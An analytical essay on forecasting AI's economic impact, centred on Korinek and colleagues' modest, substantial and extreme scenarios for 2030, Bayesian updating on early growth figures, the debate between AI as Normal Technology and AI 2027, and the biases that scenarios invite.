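| Scenario | By 2030 AI does half of all office work, and growth reaches 8 per cent. | These things could happen together. |

A point forecast is nearly always wrong by some amount, so readers need to know how large an error to expect. A probability distribution shows this, but a single outcome can seldom prove the distribution wrong. Researchers can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true, so they may never be able to score the economists' growth forecasts for rapid AI progress. A scenario makes the weakest claim. It can be impossible or inconsistent, but it isn't wrong just because its events don't happen.

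A scenario describes one possible future, but readers often mistake it for a point forecast, and the year in the title of *AI 2027* makes that mistake easier. Three of its authors later wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It reports that when the scenario came out, those three authors' median dates for AI that can do virtually everything people can were 2028, 2031 and 2031. Someone whose median is 2031 thinks such AI is as likely to arrive after that year as before it, and may still give 2027 a fair chance. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the authors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible given its level of detail.

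A median can also hide a split in opinion. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 10,980 American adults on when AI would be able to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery. While 39 per cent of respondents said by 2030, 40 per cent said never, so no single date would describe both groups.

### What a forecaster can rule out

Derek Thompson wrote that generative AI "might become anything", but a forecaster can exclude some futures. How safely depends on the grounds.

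Physical laws are the safest basis for narrowing the range of possible futures. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that a rocket's final speed is its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of its starting mass divided by its final mass. Reaching orbit takes about 9 kilometres a second. Burning hydrogen and oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second, so the rocket must weigh roughly eight times as much at launch as at the end. Gunpowder gives about 1 kilometre a second, which raises the ratio to about 8,000. Tsiolkovsky could therefore rule out gunpowder and keep liquid fuel 41 years before a rocket first reached space, but he could not use the equation to predict when anyone would build such a rocket. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) uses this example to argue that engineering analysis can reveal something about distant technologies,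 though it acknowledges choosing examples that succeeded.

Arithmetic can also rule out some futures, though usually only under certain assumptions. About 62 per cent of American workers are in what Korinek and colleagues call cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs). If AI made the supply of that work unlimited but changed nothing else, the weak-link formula implies that output would rise about sevenfold and then level off, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and workers free to move between occupations. A larger increase would require capable robots, new products, or tasks that substitute for one another more easily.

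Fitted curves are much weaker grounds for narrowing the range of possible futures. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis could be sure only that the share of people online would not exceed 100 per cent, but he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected the share to level off at around 72 per cent. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) puts the American share at about 92 per cent and still rising.

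These exclusions still allow a wide range of futures, as Joel Mokyr's idea of bounded contingency would suggest. Even for the American economy in 2030, only a few years away, economists can construct very different scenarios that are all consistent with the laws of physics and accounting.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues published their scenarios in September 2026 as a working paper of Anthropic, which has an interest in how people see AI's effects. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios, which are meant to show what different assumptions about AI would imply if the rest of the model stayed comparable.

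Each scenario starts from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI could affect 14 per cent of the economy's work tasks and people used it for a tenth of those tasks. The scenarios then diverge towards different values for the start of 2030.

| Input for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
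| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Uses in which AI replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

To a first approximation, the gain in total factor productivity is the product of the first three inputs and labour's share of income, which is 0.6. (The gain per use enters as a logarithm, so 57 per cent becomes 0.45.) In the substantial scenario this gives

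0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032,

or about 3 per cent. Daron Acemoglu's formula has much the same structure. The newer model adds what happens to workers and capital afterwards. As AI takes over cognitive tasks, some of the workers who did them have to look for other jobs. Demand for builders and nurses rises because their work complements what AI produces. Wages in cognitive jobs fall too slowly to keep everyone employed, and people need time to change occupation, so unemployment rises.

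| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | – | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
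| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn about as much as they would have without AI. They receive 45.2 per cent of an economy that is 32.4 per cent larger. If output without AI is set at 100, their income is 59.8, compared with 60 without AI. Essentially all of the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Among cognitive workers, 17.9 per cent are unemployed.

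In the extreme scenario, output rises by much more than productivity because investors add capital, and the amount they add is the hardest part of the scenario to believe. The model's capital stock is normally worth about three and a half years of output. To raise it by 56 per cent, investors must add about two years' worth of output in less than four years, on top of ordinary investment. Korinek and colleagues concede that they assume more capital than saving at historical rates would provide. They reason that much of it would be computing equipment, which the whole world can finance and companies can build in a year or two. Even the substantial scenario needs extra capital worth about half a year's output.

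Whether workers gain also depends on how easily the economy can add capital. If capital responds only a third as strongly as assumed, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 9 per cent lower than without AI instead of 10 per cent higher. If investors supply any amount of capital at the usual return, it ends up 30 per cent higher. For cognitive workers, how quickly wages adjust matters as much. If wages are fully flexible, these workers' pay falls by 42 per cent and hardly any are unemployed. If wages are very rigid, their pay rises slightly, but 24 per cent are unemployed. Each scenario therefore covers a wide range of futures, and the single numbers in the table depend on quantities that nobody has measured well.

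The model leaves out recessions, financial crises, political responses and catastrophic risks. It also leaves out advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops in 2030. In the model, workers who change occupation immediately earn the full wage of the new one, whereas displaced workers in the past have typically taken losses of 10 to 20 per cent. The model also doesn't include AI being used to develop better AI, so anyone who expects that has to build it into the inputs. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme case was closer to a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already showed. Some doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all.

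### How little one year's growth can settle

Korinek and colleagues observe that AI's effects on the labour market have been muted so far, and that two explanations fit. The economy may be in something like the modest scenario, or it may be at the very beginning of a more extreme one. They find that almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027. The paper shows yearly growth only as a graph, but its inputs and approximate equations, without the delays in the job market, imply roughly these figures:

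| Growth during | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.2% | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| 2027 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 7% |

The extreme path would be about 2.5 per cent above the no-AI path at the start of 2027, 7 or 8 per cent above it a year later, and 32 per cent above it in 2030.

Bayes' rule shows how much a forecaster could learn from the first year. It says that

P(scenario | growth) = P(growth | scenario) × P(scenario) / P(growth),

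where P(growth) is the sum of the top line over all the scenarios. Suppose she starts with equal odds on the three. Growth also varies for reasons unrelated to AI, such as oil prices and errors in the statistics. Suppose this noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points.

If measured growth in 2026 is 2.2 per cent, exactly what the modest scenario predicts, the relative likelihoods of that figure under the three scenarios are 1, 0.95 and 0.57. The extreme scenario's prediction is off by 1.6 points, about the size of a typical error. Dividing each likelihood by the sum of all three gives the revised probability of each scenario.

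| Evidence | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Growth of 2.2% in 2026 | 40% | 38% | 23% |
| Growth of 3.8% in 2026 | 24% | 33% | 43% |
| Growth of 2.2% in both 2026 and 2027 | 58% | 42% | 0.2% |

A year of ordinary growth lowers the probability of the extreme scenario only from one in three to a little under one in four. Even if growth that year exactly matches the extreme scenario, that scenario remains less likely than the other two combined.

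A second ordinary year would almost rule out the extreme scenario as specified, because 7 per cent growth would be hard to miss, but it would not rule out the same boom starting a year later. Growth in 2027 would then be just under 4 per cent, and the forecaster would be as uncertain as before. The modest and substantial scenarios would also remain nearly as hard to tell apart.

The result also depends on how noisy the growth figures are. If the noise were only half a percentage point, ordinary growth in 2026 alone would cut the probability of the extreme scenario to 0.4 per cent. National output will never be that steady, so it makes more sense to measure the inputs directly, as Korinek and colleagues suggest. How often people use AI for a task, and how much time it saves them, should change before output does. Those measurements also have large errors, as the gap between the Census Bureau's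 and McKinsey's adoption figures shows.

### AI as normal technology

Two well-known accounts of AI correspond roughly to the modest and extreme scenarios. The slower one is *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They argue that researchers invent methods, companies turn the methods into products, people adopt the products, and organisations and laws adapt, and that each stage has its own speed limit.

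Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to expect the later stages to be slow. One is that organisations are cautious where mistakes have serious consequences. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behaviour, in fields such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Caution is often justified. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

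Some products also have to be improved through use, and safety limits how quickly use can grow. The game-playing program AlphaZero needed only hours of playing against itself, whereas driverless cars took more than two decades because developers had to show that each improvement worked on the road before moving to the next. Adoption figures can also mislead readers about how much people use a technology. Americans took up generative AI unusually fast, but Narayanan notes that by August 2024 they were using it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

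Calling AI a "normal" technology doesn't imply that its effects are predictable. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say that nobody knows what AI's social effects will be in three to five years, even if its capabilities stop improving. Their best example is a forecast of the years to 2026, written in 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who disagrees with their view of AI and was later the lead author of *AI 2027*. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong, as he has conceded.

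### The reply from *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, describes a faster future, in which AI soon takes over AI research. The project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that they studied the most cautious users, while the boldest will determine the pace of change. Hospitals may still lack a good sepsis tool, but one survey found that 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to buy anything. *AI 2027* also requires quick adoption mainly by AI companies, governments and armed forces, not by the whole economy, and AI companies face little regulation and already use their own models.

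The paper also questions the speed limit on learning. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice, so learning to drive doesn't inherently take decades on the road. The paper attributes AI's slower learning to how little it learns from each example, and predicts that this will improve.

The most important reply from people who expect faster change is that sufficiently capable AI could perhaps produce the complements it needs. Factories had to wait decades for new machine tools and layouts before they could benefit fully from electricity, but AI might design such things itself, write the connecting software and even help persuade officials to remove obstacles. Delays like those that held back electricity would then shrink as AI improved. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that many of the limits are, and should be, outside AI systems, so better technical design can't remove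 them.

Each reply is right about some complements. Capable AI in 1900 could have drawn up plans for a single-storey factory with a motor on every machine, and trained engineers to build it. It would have done much less to replace a working multi-storey mill that its owner saw no reason to pull down. Laws and clinical trials are also harder for AI to speed up than plans or training.

Epoch AI finds the same gap in arguments for very fast change. Researchers have studied how capable AI might become, but hardly anyone has worked out how difficult it would be to build a particular technology with such AI. Epoch AI proposes choosing a technology, stating the number and abilities of the AI workers, and estimating how long they would need to build it. It knows of only one public attempt, in which Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and calculated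 that it could double in size within weeks. Until there are more estimates like this, the claim that AI would quickly build its own complements is a guess about many different engineering problems.

The two camps disagree less about the near future. In July 2025, members of both looked for strong short-term disagreements at a two-day workshop and found none. In the essay they published that November, they agreed that AI would probably soon match experts on most existing tests, and that it might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They also agreed that if, within ten years, anyone develops and deploys AI that can do virtually everything people can, the slower view, held by Narayanan and Kapoor, will have failed or stopped being useful.

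At the time, everyone involved thought such AI would probably not arrive before 2029. The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates earlier, so its forecasts may now differ from Narayanan and Kapoor's for the next two years as well.

### The history each side assumes

Fisher and Severini argue that such disputes are mostly about history and philosophy rather than technology. They divide the participants into transformationalists, who expect advanced AI to remake society, and sceptics. They argue that each side has to take a position on three questions: whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress speeds up in the long run.

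They illustrate the last question with an imagined contest between innovations and bottlenecks. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, and growth stays steady if the two keep pace. If innovations multiply faster, each makes the next easier and growth accelerates without an obvious limit. People have long been confident about the outcome. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who had started from the doubling of coal production, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

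Fisher and Severini are right that no study of today's models can settle what happens over a century. But parts of the dispute can be measured, so they go too far in saying that the answers are beyond scientific proof. They cite research suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If so, research effort has to grow by about 5.5 per cent a year to keep progress steady. Economists can collect evidence on whether AI adds more than that to the world's effective research effort, though the question is difficult.

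They also warn that belief in transformation can be self-fulfilling. Companies and governments that think advanced AI is inevitable will race to build it first, which makes it more likely. A forecaster who assumes advanced AI is inevitable may therefore influence the outcome.

### What the extra output is for

In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the economist Diane Coyle criticises the scenarios because they cover how much more AI will let people produce, but not what people will want. She names Anthropic's as an example. In her view, growth comes from solving problems that people still have, and a problem stops driving growth once a technology has solved it.

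Printing put copyists out of work and changed Europe, and a monk who copied books by hand in 1450 might have expected it to drive the whole economy. It is now about 0.5 per cent of British output, and electricity generation is about 2 per cent. In the mid-19th century, people had to work three hours to buy an hour of good reading light. By the late 20th century they had to work less than half a second, a fall of more than 20,000-fold. People spend so little on light partly because the technology made it so cheap.

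Korinek and colleagues' model includes part of this argument. Its tasks are complements, so when AI makes some of them cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on those and a larger share on the rest. But the model treats output as a single good and leaves out new wants, so it can't show what people would buy if the economy were a third larger. This omission matters for the forecast as well as for ethics. If people mostly want things that AI can't supply, such as care from another person, output will grow more slowly than the model suggests. Coyle predicts that value will shift towards human relationships, trust and handmade things. She could be wrong about which wants will grow, and the most important one may not exist yet, as with the uses of radio.

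We also cannot infer much about growth during the transition from a technology's small share of the economy today. Electricity, for example, helped raise factory productivity in the 1920s, whatever its share of output is now.

### Hazards of scenarios

A set of scenarios may leave out what happens. Suppose a collapse in AI shares causes a recession in 2027, and output falls by 1 per cent. Starting from equal odds and the same noise as before, Bayes' rule would raise the probability of the modest scenario to 86 per cent, although none of the three scenarios includes a financial crisis. The rule divides probability only among the listed scenarios. A careful forecaster would notice that even the closest scenario had missed by more than twice the typical error, and would treat that as a reason to extend the list. Reserving some probability for "something else" from the start also allows for outcomes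 missing from the list.

Adding detail to a story about the future makes it less likely to be right, but easier to picture and so more convincing. A story with 20 independent events, each 95 per cent likely, has only a 36 per cent chance of being entirely right. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. Another group judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break off. The second group gave a higher answer, although the second story can't be more likely than the first.

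Lifland acknowledges this drawback, but thinks detailed scenarios are worth writing because vague ones commit the writer to very little. The grading of *AI 2027* supports him. Its predicted pace could be compared with what happened only because the scenario included specific events and dates.

When there are three scenarios, people are also drawn to the middle one. In an experiment that Itamar Simonson and Tversky published in 1992, buyers divided evenly between a cheap camera and a better one, but when a third, much more expensive camera was added, more than half chose the middle one. Beliefs may not work in exactly the same way as purchases, but a reader with no other guidance could easily take "substantial" as the sensible forecast between two exaggerations, even though its position depends on which extremes the authors chose.

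When Korinek and colleagues fed each surveyed American adult's answers into the model, the median result for output in 2030 was 8.6 per cent above the no-AI path. Half of the results fell outside the range from 3 to 19 per cent. The median is very close to the 8.3 per cent in the substantial scenario, the middle one, but this doesn't show that respondents favoured that scenario, because they didn't choose between scenarios. Their median answer on what AI will be able to do was nearer the extreme scenario, and their median answer on how often it will replace workers was nearer the modest one. For several settings that the survey didn't cover, the researchers also used the substantial scenario's values.

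The middle scenario also differs from the average of the three. If all three are equally likely, the expected gain in output is (1.6 + 8.3 + 32.4)/3, or about 14 per cent, which matches none of the scenarios. A government that planned for 14 per cent would be badly prepared for both the modest scenario and the extreme one.
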